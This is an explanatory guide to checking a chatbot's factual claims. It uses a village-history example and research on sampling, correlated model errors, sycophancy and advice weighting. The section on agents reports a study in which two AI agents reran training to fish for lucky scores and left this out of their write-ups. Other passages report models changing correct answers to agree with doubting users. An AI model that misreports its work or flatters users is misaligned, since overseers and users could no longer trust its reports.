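With local history, most of the contradictions a reader can catch involve dates and sums. Suppose the model writes that the village school opened in 1872 and closed in 1968 after 106 years. The difference is 96 years, so at least one of the three numbers is wrong. A sentence with only one date can't contradict itself like this. The user can ask for a short history of the school to give errors more chances to show, but this only helps if they look for conflicts and don't treat the extra detail as evidence that the answer is right.

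Finding no contradiction is only mild reassurance. An invented date can fit perfectly well into an invented history.

### Sources that don't support the claim

Citing a source makes an answer look more reliable, even to people who haven't opened the source. In the experiment described in *When Should I Trust This?*, labels showing sources or confidence got the highest ratings for accuracy and trust before participants learned which answers were right. The differences between labels were small and largely disappeared once participants knew the truth. A source supports an answer only if it contains the claim, and its mere presence, like a confident tone, is little evidence that the answer is right.

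A citation can fail to support a claim in at least three ways. The source may not exist, it may not address the point, or it may support only a weaker claim. Illingworth (2026), in *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, reports that chatbots used to give him references that didn't exist but that this has almost stopped. He now sees overclaims, where the source is real but the summary goes further than it does. For example, a summary may turn a correlation into a cause or present a limitation as a key finding.

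Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee found a similar problem when they compared almost 5,000 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* reports that the models drew inaccurate conclusions in 73% of cases at worst. Illingworth adds that in one part of the study, AI summaries were nearly five times as likely to contain broad generalisations as experts' summaries of the same medical articles. Newer models did worse overall than earlier ones, although the Claude models stayed close to the original texts.

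To spot an overclaim, the user has to compare the wording of the claim with that of the source. If a parish newsletter reports that the county planned to close the school in 1968, it doesn't support the statement that the school closed that year, because the plan may have failed or taken years. The words most worth comparing are verbs ("planned" and "closed", or "was linked to" and "caused") and words that set limits, such as "some", "in this village" or "among these patients".

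Illingworth asks the model to quote the exact sentence that supports each claim, which makes it faster to compare the claim with its source. He warns that the model can invent the quotation as well as the source, so the user still has to open the page and find the sentence.

A precise detail with no source is also a warning sign. People who measure something usually record how they did it, so a real figure should be traceable to a document. "The school closed on 19 July 1968 with 23 pupils" sounds better researched than "the school closed in the late 1960s", but it contains more details that could be wrong. If the model can't give a source for the number of pupils, the user shouldn't trust that number or treat it as a sign that the date is accurate.

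Missing sources are weaker evidence of an error on the 30 well-documented claims. A model can learn the date of a national election from thousands of pages and still be unable to name any of them.

### Asking again in a fresh conversation

A model picks each piece of text partly at random, so it may answer the same question differently if asked again. It should usually repeat an answer it knows, but its guesses often vary. A DeepSeek model gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai in three attempts, so anyone could tell it was guessing without knowing the right date.

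Farquhar and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a measure called semantic entropy. They sampled several answers to a question and grouped those with the same meaning, so that "1968" and "it closed in 1968" counted as one answer. They then calculated how spread out the answers were across the groups. In the simplest version, if *p* is the share of answers in each group, then

semantic entropy = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*,

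where the sum runs over all the groups. The result is zero when every answer means the same thing, and it rises as the answers scatter.

| Five answers to "When did the school close?" | Size of groups | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 1968 every time | 5 | 0 |
| 1968 four times, 1974 once | 4, 1 | 0.72 |
| 1968 three times, 1974 once, 1981 once | 3, 1, 1 | 1.37 |
| Five different years | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2.32 |

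The measure predicted errors better than earlier measures that treated different wordings of the same answer as different answers. Farquhar and colleagues tested models that are now old, so the accuracy figures may not apply to current models. The user doesn't need the formula, since counting how many attempts agree gives nearly the same information. The procedure has five steps.

1. Turn the claim into an open question that doesn't contain the answer. "In what year did the school close?" is better than "Did the school close in 1968?"
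2. Start a new conversation for each attempt, with any memory of earlier chats switched off, so that the model can't see what it answered before.
3. Ask the question three to five times, in the same words and with the same search setting.
4. Group the answers by meaning, using the rule already chosen for the test set on how close a date has to be. Count "I don't know" as a separate answer.
5. Compare the groups with the claim in the report. If the answers scatter, or most of them disagree with the claim, treat it as doubtful.

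Agreement between repeated answers means more when a question has many possible answers. If a model guessed evenly among ten plausible years, three attempts would all match 1% of the time, compared with 25% for evenly split guesses on a yes-or-no question. Models tend to favour some answers, so chance agreement is probably more common than these figures suggest. Comparing repeated answers therefore works better for names, dates and quantities than for questions with only two or three possible answers.

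The main weakness of the method is that an error the model repeats every time looks like knowledge. Suppose the model has confused the village with its namesake in another county, where the school did close in 1968. It may give 1968 in all five attempts, with a semantic entropy of zero. The same can happen when a popular website has the wrong date or when the model's information is outdated. Search can also create false agreement if every attempt finds the same faulty page.

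The user can estimate the size of this problem by asking each of the 20 questions in the test set three more times. In the earlier example, the model got 14 right and 6 wrong. Suppose the results are as follows.

| Three fresh attempts | Original answer right | Original answer wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All match the original answer | 12 | 2 | 86% |
| At least one differs | 2 | 4 | 33% |

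In this example, an answer that changes between attempts is probably wrong, but two of the 14 answers that stayed the same are also wrong. A user who treated full agreement between attempts as proof would print both errors. The sample is small, so the true rates could be quite different.

A low rating and a changing answer may both come from the same gap in the model's knowledge, so the user also shouldn't count them as separate pieces of evidence. A changing answer is most useful when it reveals a problem with one of the six highly rated claims, because nothing else has cast doubt on those.

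Asking a different model can expose some of the mistakes that one model repeats. Yazan and colleagues found that people who consulted additional AI sources tended to be more accurate, though those people may have been more careful to begin with. Models that learned from the same web pages can share errors, so agreement between two models is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent witnesses. Disagreement is more informative, because at least one of the models must be wrong.

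### Why "are you sure?" is a weak test

Many users test an answer by asking "are you sure?" in the same conversation. Unlike a fresh attempt, this shows the model its first answer and suggests that the user doubts it. Seeing the first answer may lead the model to defend a mistake, if Steyvers and colleagues are right that models write text to fit an answer they have already given. The suggestion of doubt may lead it to abandon a correct answer to agree with the user.

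Laban and colleagues (2023), in *Are You Sure?*, challenged ten models' answers on seven kinds of task. The models changed their answers 46% of the time on average, and every model was less accurate afterwards. Newer models may be less easily swayed, but Illingworth, writing from experience in November 2026, said that chatbots will still agree with users who are wrong.

Changes of answer would still be useful if models made them mainly when they were wrong. Suppose a model is moderately more likely to abandon a wrong answer than a right one. It answers 100 local questions and gets 70 right. When challenged, it abandons 18 of its 30 wrong answers (60%) and 28 of its 70 right ones (40%). That makes 46 changes, the same rate as in the experiment.

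| Response to "are you sure?" | Originally right | Originally wrong | Share originally right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes its answer | 28 | 18 | 61% |
| Keeps its answer | 42 | 12 | 78% |

Even after the model has backed down, its first answer is more likely to be right than wrong. A user who dropped every answer that the model abandoned would discard 18 wrong answers and 28 correct ones. The user does learn something from asking the question here, but much less than the model's apology would suggest.

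A user who names the answer they suspect is right learns almost nothing if the model agrees. When the user writes "I thought it was 1985", for example, the model may take the date from the user. To test the date fairly, the user should ask again in a new conversation without mentioning 1985 and see whether the model gives it.

### A summary with an invented 27%

In April 2026, Illingworth asked Claude to summarise a research paper. Claude wrote that the paper had proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%. Illingworth knew this was false because he had written the paper with Kirsten Jack. They had run poetry workshops with two community groups, one in Manchester for people with mental health needs and one in Bristol for refugees and people seeking asylum. They then analysed the poems to understand what the participants knew and thought about environmental change.

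Illingworth writes that he couldn't have spotted the error from the summary alone if the paper had been someone else's. Going through the summary point by point suggests he is mostly right, although a reader who also knew the paper's title had one good clue.

| In the summary | In the paper | What a stranger could have noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Confident, well-written prose | A qualitative study | Nothing useful, since a true summary would read the same way |
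| The paper "proved" an effect | An analysis of what people expressed in poems | A weak warning, because one study seldom proves an effect |
| The effect was on memory | Nothing about memory | A strong warning, but only with the title to hand |
| The effect was 27% | No such figure | A precise number that needs a source |
| Published in 2019 | Published in 2018 | Nothing, without looking it up |

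The paper, "Rhyme and reason: using poetry to talk to underserved audiences about environmental change", appeared in the journal *Climate Risk Management*. A memory experiment would be surprising in a paper with that title. Researchers sometimes report results that their titles don't mention, but the mismatch is a good reason to open the paper.

The 27% figure is harder to judge. Illingworth remarks that a number like this makes a sentence feel checked. A careful reader could ask how the gain was measured. The researchers would have needed a memory test and a comparison, such as a group that read no poetry. If the summary mentioned neither, the reader would have had reason to doubt the figure but no proof that it was wrong, because summaries often leave out such details.

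The wrong year is the least visible and least serious error, and the easiest to confirm, since the journal's page gives the date. A reader who found it might reasonably have checked the rest more carefully. But if the year had been correct, checking it would not have helped the reader judge the 27% figure.

Asking for the summary again in a new conversation might have exposed the error. If the model had invented the figure at random, another attempt would probably have produced a different number or none. If it had confused the paper with a real study of poetry and memory, it could have repeated the 27% every time. Opening the paper would have exposed the error in either case, because its methods have nothing to do with memory.

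Our user is in something like Illingworth's position on the village school, because the note about the neighbour gives them a reason to doubt the date 1968, however well the sentence reads. On the local claims where the user wrote "I don't know", they are like a stranger reading the summary, and an answer with no visible flaw could still be wrong.

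## Deciding which answers to check and how

To catch an error that leaves no trace in the text, the user has to compare the answer with something outside it. That takes time, so a check is worth making only when

probability of error × chance that the check finds it × cost of an undetected error > cost of the check.

The time spent checking and the harm from errors have to be measured in the same unit, and minutes suit a report. Suppose a check takes 5 minutes and finds 90% of errors, and an error that reaches readers takes 60 minutes to correct and apologize for. A documented claim has a 5% chance of being wrong, so checking it saves 0.05 × 0.9 × 60 = 2.7 minutes on average, less than the 5 minutes the check takes. A local claim has a 30% chance of being wrong, so checking it saves 16.2 minutes on average and is well worth doing.

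The answer changes if errors are more serious. If an undetected error wastes 600 minutes, perhaps because the report is going to a printer, checking a documented claim saves 27 minutes, so the user should check everything.

| Plan | Time spent checking | Expected errors left | Total cost, 60 minutes per error | Total cost, 600 minutes per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check nothing | 0 | 4.5 | 270 | 2,700 |
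| Check the ten local claims | 50 | 1.8 | 158 | 1,130 |
| Check all 40 | 200 | 0.45 | 227 | 470 |

The break-even probability of error is the time a check takes divided by the product of the other two quantities. If an error wastes 60 minutes, this is 5 / (0.9 × 60), or about 9%. If it wastes 600 minutes, the break-even probability is about 0.9%. The six local claims that the model rated highly had an error rate of about 17% in the test set, which is above even the 9% threshold, so they are worth checking too. The four with lower ratings come first because their error rate was 50%. The school's closing date also belongs near the top of the list because it conflicts with what the user wrote down about the neighbour.

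Five minutes is only an average. Confirming an election date on an official results page may take 30 seconds, and when a check is that quick, even a claim with a 5% chance of error is worth checking. One check can also cover several claims. If the user suspects that the model has confused the village with its namesake, looking up which village a few of the details belong to could settle half the local claims.

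### Spot checks of the rest

The decision to leave the 30 documented claims unchecked depends on an estimated error rate of 5%. If the true rate were 20%, the user would be skipping checks worth about 11 minutes each. Spot-checking a few of the claims protects against this.

If the user checks six of the 30, they should choose them at random, because a sample of the most suspicious claims would exaggerate the error rate. If the true rate is 5%, the chance of finding two or more errors is about 3%, so two errors would be a good reason to check the other 24. One error is harder to interpret, since it would turn up about a fifth of the time even if the 5% estimate were right. In that case, the user could check six more.

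Finding no errors in six checks is only mildly reassuring, because it would still happen about 26% of the time if the true error rate were 20%. The checks take 30 minutes and save about 16 minutes on average if the 5% estimate is right, so the user spends a net 14 minutes or so to guard against a bad estimate.

### Choosing a check that won't repeat the mistake

The 90% in the example assumes a good check. A check finds more errors when it is more accurate and more independent of the model. The more independent it is, the less likely it is that the cause of the model's mistake will also mislead the check. The table lists kinds of checks from most to least independent.

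| Check | Example | How the mistake could survive |
|---|---|---|
| Run or compute the result | Work out how long the school was open from its two dates | The model supplied a wrong date |
| Open the primary source | Read the county's closure order | The order concerns a different village |
| Ask a person who knows | Ask the neighbour who was in the last class | The neighbour misremembers, or looked it up online |
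| Ask a different model | Put the question to another company's model | Both models learned from the same faulty page |
| Ask the same model again | Start a fresh conversation | The model repeats its error |

The order is a rule of thumb, and a source's accuracy can matter more. The neighbour's memory is independent of any website, so it would almost certainly reveal an error of 17 years, but it could easily miss an error of one year, whereas the closure order would reveal both.

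A primary source is the original record. A local history website may have copied its date from another site or from a chatbot, in which case it adds little evidence. A reference supplied by the model isn't a check until the user opens it. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), Manrique and colleagues tested 15 models without internet access. Only about half of the legal provisions the models cited were correct. The rest were the wrong provision or didn't exist.

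Asking the same model again comes last because a model can be consistently wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed results from 53 students who each put hard science questions to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models 50 times. GPT-4.1 itself gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and 48% of those repeated answers were wrong. The model is old and the questions had only four options, so the figure would probably be lower for a current model asked for a date.

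### How often different models make the same mistake

A different model would be nearly as good as a human witness if its errors were unrelated to the first model's. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how far apart the two situations are. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, then

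chance that both accept the same false claim = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

If two models have error rates of 10% and 5% and their errors are independent, both would accept a false claim 0.5% of the time. If the weaker model also made every error the better one made, that figure would be 5%, and a second opinion from the weaker model would never expose the better model's mistakes.

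Real models fall between these extremes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × average correlation),

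where *k* is the number of models. For nine models it gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. Some of these errors are debatable, because the right answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, and Kohli deliberately included items on which people disagreed.

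Legal questions have firmer answers, and the Colombian test gave a similar result. On 305 multiple-choice questions, the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Some of that agreement is chance, since each question had only three wrong options, and a few of the hardest questions were unfair, such as those about a document the models hadn't seen. A majority vote of all 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, though a user can't be sure in advance which model will be best. Manrique and colleagues found that at least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, so when the vote was wrong, at least one model had usually chosen the right answer.

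A vote among models cannot produce the right answer to a question that all of them get wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers and found that all of them failed on 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, more than twice the share predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. The 5.2% figure rests on only 17 problems, and errors in the answer key would also make every model appear to fail. On hard science questions without multiple-choice options, the share was 12.7%.

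Choosing a second model from another company helps only a little. Gorbett and colleagues compared pairs among 15 open models, using simple classifiers that read each model's internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that rate rose slightly. The rate varied far more between individual pairs, from 0.5% to 29%, and depended on each model's accuracy as well as the correlation between their errors. Accuracy on the subject is therefore a better first criterion for choosing a second model than which company made it.

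Better models may also share more of their remaining mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that pairs of models agreed more often on wrong answers when both were more accurate.

### Two models and two witnesses

Suppose two people try to remember what year various village schools closed, and each is right 70% of the time. They have never spoken to each other or read the same account. When both are wrong, they name the same wrong year one time in ten.

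Now we replace them with two models that are also right 70% of the time. Their errors have a correlation of 0.4, close to Kohli's figure and to the 0.38 and 0.46 that Chen measured on two sets of questions. When both are wrong, they give the same wrong year 60% of the time, roughly the rate Kohli cites from earlier research on some benchmarks. The table shows the expected results for 1,000 local claims.

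| Result | Two independent witnesses | Two models |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 490 | 574 |
| One right, one wrong | 420 | 252 |
| Both wrong, different years | 81 | 70 |
| Both wrong, same year | 9 | 104 |
| Share of matching answers that are right | 98% | 85% |

The models agree more often than the witnesses, but their agreement is weaker evidence. After two witnesses agree, the chance of error is about 2%, well below the 9% threshold, so the user can stop checking. After two models agree, it is still about 15%, so the user still needs to check a primary source. The 60% rate at which models match when both are wrong comes mostly from multiple-choice tests, and their wrong answers may vary more when they have to supply a year. If that rate were only 30%, the chance of error would be about 8%, just under the threshold.

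A second model can still be worth using because it is quick. For the 30 documented claims, where a five-minute check isn't worthwhile, the same assumptions imply that a second model's answer would differ from about three-quarters of the wrong answers. If getting the second answer takes a minute per claim and the user looks up only the claims where the answers differ, the user spends about 1.3 minutes per claim and saves about 2. This small gain would disappear if the two models shared more of their errors.

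Gorbett and colleagues also describe a test that doesn't require the user to know the right answer. The user asks about a claim and its opposite in separate conversations, for example whether the school closed before 1975 and whether it closed in 1975 or later. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. In their experiments, the test exposed between 30% and 78% of the errors that two models shared in their written answers. It missed the rest because both models accepted the false claim and consistently rejected the true one.

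### Checking an agent's work

When a model works alone for hours, it usually gives the user a report on what it did. That report is more text from the same model, so it belongs at the bottom of the ranking. The user should inspect the product and the logs that record each action.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI, a research group, asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a better way of training language models. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised AI chips. The researchers compared the results with those of a recent human method that neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after adjusting for how much it slowed training. Fable 5 achieved no real gain.

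The write-ups gave a better impression than the transcripts. Both models had rerun almost identical training several times, which gives a useless method more chances to get a lucky score. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten runs will typically be about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, even when the method does nothing. Both models recognised in their transcripts that reruns would inflate their results. Fable 5 described its own as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them in its write-up only in passing and only for some of the measurements. GPT-5.6 Sol left them out of its write-up.

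Both write-ups also described their methods at length but barely acknowledged the existing work behind those methods. Owen and Bye consider the write-ups misleading by omission rather than directly untrue. Someone who checked each sentence of such a report might therefore find nothing false, and would see the problem only by comparing the report with the log.

These are early results from one task, so they can't show how often agents mislead in ordinary work. Owen and Bye also leave open whether the models meant to cheat or were confused, but the user needs to check in either case.

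Two studies give further reason to look at the product. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models met an average of 65% of the marking criteria on tasks that Epoch's own staff do, such as graphic design and planning research. A month later, Hong (2026) tested six models for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

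Suppose our user had asked an agent to collect the 40 claims, and the agent said at the end of its report that it had verified every claim against a primary source. The user can check the claims as described above, and can check the agent's statement against the log of pages it opened. If the agent opened nine pages and none of them mentions the school, the statement is false, and the user can tell this without knowing when the school closed.

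Logs can run to thousands of lines, so it helps to search them for particular things:

- failed or repeated attempts that the report leaves out
- sources that the report cites but the agent never opened
- tests that the agent changed or skipped
- earlier work that the agent copied without credit.

Another model can help find these passages, but the user should read them directly. For code or calculations, the best check is to rerun the final version from the start, with new data if possible.

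### Why people check, or don't

People rarely use anything like the rule above to choose their checks. In the experiment on warm chatbots by Yazan and colleagues, 199 people answered six questions with help from a chatbot that gave wrong answers half the time. A browser extension recorded the pages they opened. 82 people consulted at least one source other than AI on every question, and 63 never consulted one. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to look elsewhere, and people who thought a question was hard for the chatbot were more likely to consult a website. But they were no more likely to open another source when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right, so a lot of their effort went into confirming correct answers.

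In this experiment, people who consulted other AI sources were more accurate, while visiting more ordinary websites was not associated with a similar gain. This seems to contradict the ranking of checks, but consulting more AI sources was associated with significantly higher accuracy only when the chatbot was right, so it may mostly have reassured people about good answers. The researchers also chose questions on which web pages conflict, and took the wrong options from misleading search results. Browsing search results for such a question is a much weaker check than opening a primary source, so having looked an answer up can be very little reason to rely on it.

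People may doubt an answer without checking it, or check it without making a better decision. In a literature review summarised by Analysis Group (2026), Laura O'Laughlin, Simon Blanchard and Aaron Garvey distinguish scepticism (recognising that an answer may be wrong), verification (consulting a source) and reliance (using the answer). They argue that research often confuses the three.

In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) planted plausible errors in the answers a chatbot gave to 77 people who were solving a quiz, summarising an article and planning a trip. Some of those who let the errors through had hesitated and asked follow-up questions, but they asked the chatbot itself, the least independent source available, and then accepted its answer. People who let more errors through also tended to skip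 the task instructions and paste whole blocks of text, while those who caught more tended to read the task carefully and edit what they pasted. These are correlations, so forcing people to edit pasted text might not make them better at finding errors.

*Fluency should raise the standard of proof* (Neely, 2026) cites an F-Secure survey of 1,500 AI users in which 70% said they checked answers only sometimes, rarely or never. The most common reason was that the answer "sounded right". Users can counter this by deciding which kinds of claim to check before they read the answers, based on the base rates and how much harm an error would do. They can add to the list after reading, but shouldn't remove a claim because it reads well.

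### When checking uses up the time saved

Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) objects that double-checking can take up the hours the AI tool saved. It adds that workers under pressure to do more will inevitably cut corners.

Whether the objection holds depends on how long the work would have taken without the model. Suppose the user could research a documented fact in 5 minutes and a local one in 20. All 40 would then take 350 minutes, with 0.4 errors on average. At 60 minutes per error, the total is 374 minutes, compared with 158 for using the model and checking the ten local claims. At 600 minutes per error, the total is 590 minutes, compared with 470 for using the model and checking everything. Using the model still saves time, but the saving falls from 58% to 20%.

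The saving can disappear when checking an answer takes as long as finding it, as may happen with some local claims if the only record is in an archive across the county. A 20-minute check that saves 16.2 minutes fails the rule. The user can then accept the risk, tell readers that the date is uncertain, or leave it out, which is often the best choice for a detail the report doesn't need. If the date is essential, getting it wrong would probably do more harm than losing 60 minutes, and the trip to the archive is worth making.

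The objection is stronger for open-ended work. Owen and Bye conclude that an AI system is less useful for research if someone has to check all of its work carefully. An expert may need hours to discover that an apparent improvement came from lucky reruns. Agents are more useful on tasks where the user can test the result quickly, such as writing a program that must produce the right totals.

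## Combining a model's answer with your own judgement

Sometimes the user disagrees with the model and has no time to check. Suppose one of the local claims concerns whether the old post office stood on Church Lane or Mill Lane. The user has noted a 70% probability for Church Lane, but the model answers Mill Lane. The county archive is shut until Monday, and the report is due tonight. The user has to decide how much to change their estimate in response to the model's answer.

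### Updating on one answer

Call Church Lane A and Mill Lane B, and suppose the model is right 80% of the time on local questions with two possible answers. (That is higher than the 70% base rate for local claims because even a guess between two answers is right half the time.)

If a calibrated user is 70% sure of A on each of 1,000 questions, A is right in 700 of them and B in 300. The model wrongly answers B in 20% of the 700, which is 140, and rightly answers B in 80% of the 300, which is 240. So when the model answers B, it is right in 240 of 380 cases, or 63%. The user should now think Mill Lane (B) somewhat more likely than Church Lane (A).

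This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. If *c* is the user's confidence in A and *r* is the model's reliability, then after the model answers B,

probability of B = (1 − *c*)*r* / [(1 − *c*)*r* + *c*(1 − *r*)].

| Initial confidence in A | Probability of B if the model answers B | Probability of A if the model answers A |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 80% |
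| 60% | 73% | 86% |
| 70% | 63% | 90% |
| 80% | 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 31% | 97% |

B is more likely than A when (1 − *c*)*r* is greater than *c*(1 − *r*), which simplifies to *r* > *c*. The user should therefore switch when the model's reliability is higher than their own confidence. A user who starts at 90% confidence should keep answer A, but the disagreement should lower their confidence to 69%.

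The accuracy of the result depends on the two numbers that go into it. Koriat and colleagues found that people who were 90% confident were right only about 75% of the time. If that is true of our user, the right figure to enter is 75%, which raises B from 31% to 57% and favours switching. The figure for the model's reliability should also be as specific as possible. If the model gave Mill Lane a low rating, and its low-rated answers to such questions are right only 60% of the time, a user who is 70% sure should stay with Church Lane.

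Even at 63%, Mill Lane would be wrong more than a third of the time, so the user may still be better off leaving the street out.

Most of the 40 claims have more than two possible answers, which makes a specific answer stronger evidence. For example, the model answered that the school closed in 1968, but the user knows that a neighbour born later was in the last class. Suppose the user gives 1968 a 1 in 200 chance of being right. If the model is right 70% of the time and spreads its errors evenly over 20 wrong years, it has a 70% chance of answering 1968 if that is the right year and a 1.5% chance if it isn't. The answer is 47 times likelier if 1968 is right, so the chance of 1968 rises from 0.5% to about 19%.

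That large increase depends on the model being no more likely to give 1968 by mistake than any other wrong year. If the school in the village of the same name closed in 1968, and half of the model's wrong answers would be that year, the chance rises only to about 2%.

### What breaks the calculation

The formula assumes that the model's errors are independent of the user's. If the user once read "Church Lane" on a local history website and the model learned it from the same page, the model's agreement adds no new evidence and the user should stay at 70%.

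Partial overlap is more common. Suppose the user's errors and the model's have a correlation of 0.4, the figure used earlier for two models. When the model agrees with a user who is 70% sure, A rises only to 83% instead of 90%. When the model disagrees, B rises to 71% instead of 63%, because shared errors remove 73 of the 1,000 questions from each kind of disagreement. The cases in which only the user is right fall from 140 to 67, and those in which only the model is right fall from 240 to 167. The more reliable of the two is therefore right in a larger share of the remaining disagreements. The switching point doesn't change, so a shared source causes most of its harm when the user and the model agree.

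A leading question also makes agreement weaker evidence. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) uses a simple model in which an answer repeats the user's stated view with probability λ and otherwise reports what the AI model's own information suggests. If the user writes "It was Church Lane, wasn't it?" and λ is 50%, the AI model answers A 90% of the time when A is right and 60% of the time when it is wrong. Its agreement then raises the user's confidence only from 70% to 78%. If it answers B despite the hint, that answer is as strong evidence as it would be without the hint, because under these assumptions only the AI model's own information could have produced it.

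The error grows over a conversation. A user who took three such agreements as independent and impartial would go from 70% confidence to over 99%. If the model were only repeating the user's view, their confidence should have stayed at 70%. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) shows mathematically that even a perfect Bayesian reasoner can grow more confident without getting closer to the truth, if a chatbot picks examples to fit the user's hypothesis and the user mistakes them for a fair sample. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026), the chatbot has the same effect by choosing which facts to mention.

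People can also count a persuasive argument twice. The model's 80% record is based on answers that came with explanations, so the 63% already accounts for the explanation. A user who moves to 63% because of the answer, and then treats the explanation as a second source of equal quality, ends up at 87%.

An argument deserves extra weight if the user can check part of it independently. If the model's argument includes the claim that Church Lane was built after the post office closed, and the user knows this is true, the user has a new reason to prefer Mill Lane. The model's track record then hardly matters, because the reason would be just as good if it came from a stranger.

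### How psychologists measure the weight of advice

Psychologists study these decisions with the judge-advisor method, which Sniezek and Buckley introduced in 1995. A participant makes an estimate, sees someone else's, and then gives a final one. The weight of advice, described earlier, is the share of the gap between the first two estimates that the participant closes in the final one.

The best weight depends on how accurate each side is. If *u* is the user's average squared error, *m* is the advisor's, and their errors are independent and don't lean in one direction, the weight that minimises the error of the final estimate is

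best weight on the advice = *u* / (*u* + *m*).

If the user and the model are equally reliable, the best weight for the model's answer is 50%, which gives a simple average. When the user thinks the school had 60 pupils at its peak and the model answers 100, the best estimate is then 80. If the model's typical error is half the user's, its squared error is a quarter as large, so the best weight rises to 80% and the estimate becomes 92.

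People usually adjust their estimates towards advice less than they should. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, put the typical weight on another person's advice at 30–35%. When two judges are equally good, moving a third of the way towards the other's estimate gives an average squared error about 11% higher than moving halfway. Researchers often attribute this underweighting to egocentrism, the tendency to favour an opinion because it is one's own.

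Averaging makes sense when both figures are imprecise estimates of the same thing. If you and the model disagree about whether a school closed in 1985 or 1968, averaging the dates gives about 1976, which nobody has any reason to believe. The model may have confused two villages, in which case one of the dates is for a different school.

Logg and colleagues tested whether people discount a computer's advice more than a person's. In one experiment, 202 people estimated a man's weight from a photograph. They all then saw the same advice, 163 pounds, which was the average of 415 earlier guesses and one pound off the man's true weight. Some participants read that the advice came from an algorithm, and others read that it came from people. In other experiments, people predicted positions in the music charts or how attractive one person would find another.

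| Task | Weight on "algorithm" | Weight on "people" |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing a weight | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Predicting chart positions | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Predicting attraction | 0.38 | 0.26 |

People gave more weight to identical advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the experiment on attraction, and on average the researchers wrongly expected people to prefer human advice. Earlier work had found that people turn away from algorithms after seeing them make mistakes, and many had taken this as evidence of a general dislike of algorithms.

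Algorithm appreciation, as Logg and colleagues call it, weakened when people chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. National security professionals also relied on algorithmic advice less than lay people did, which made their estimates less accurate. Even in the tasks shown in the table, people gave the algorithm too little weight. The best weight in the first task was probably close to 100%, because an average of 415 guesses is usually far better than one guess.

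These experiments used one-line descriptions of an algorithm rather than chatbots, and more recent results are mixed. In a forecasting experiment described in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), participants gave a weight of 0.41 to a personal AI's advice and 0.44 to a human expert's. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) distinguishes liking advice from following it. Participants preferred the AI's advice about a donation, but they made much the same donations as people who had talked to a human or had no advice. Donation choices may depend more on values than on facts, so this result may not apply to questions with a right answer.

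### Following a chatbot that is wrong half the time

People readily accept wrong answers from chatbots, which is surprising if they usually give advice too little weight. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran three experiments with 1,372 people and 9,593 answers. Participants attempted seven short puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

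Participants with AI could consult a chatbot running GPT-4o next to each puzzle. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer on about half of the puzzles and the tempting wrong answer on the rest, each with a short explanation. In Study 1 (359 participants), people without AI got 45.8% of the puzzles right. People with AI got 71.0% right when the chatbot was set to be correct, a gain of about 25 percentage points, and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong, a loss of about 14 points (the paper's abstract gives 15).

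People who opened the chat followed 79.8% of the wrong answers and 92.7% of the right ones. These rates cover only the puzzles where people opened the chat, which was about half of them. Across all the puzzles where the chatbot was set to be wrong, people consulted it and followed it about 42% of the time. Access to AI also raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, although half of the available answers were wrong.

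Shaw and Nave see this as evidence of cognitive surrender, but they also write that it is "not inherently irrational", since deferring to a better system can be the best policy. How much of the participants' behaviour was a mistake depends on what they could know.

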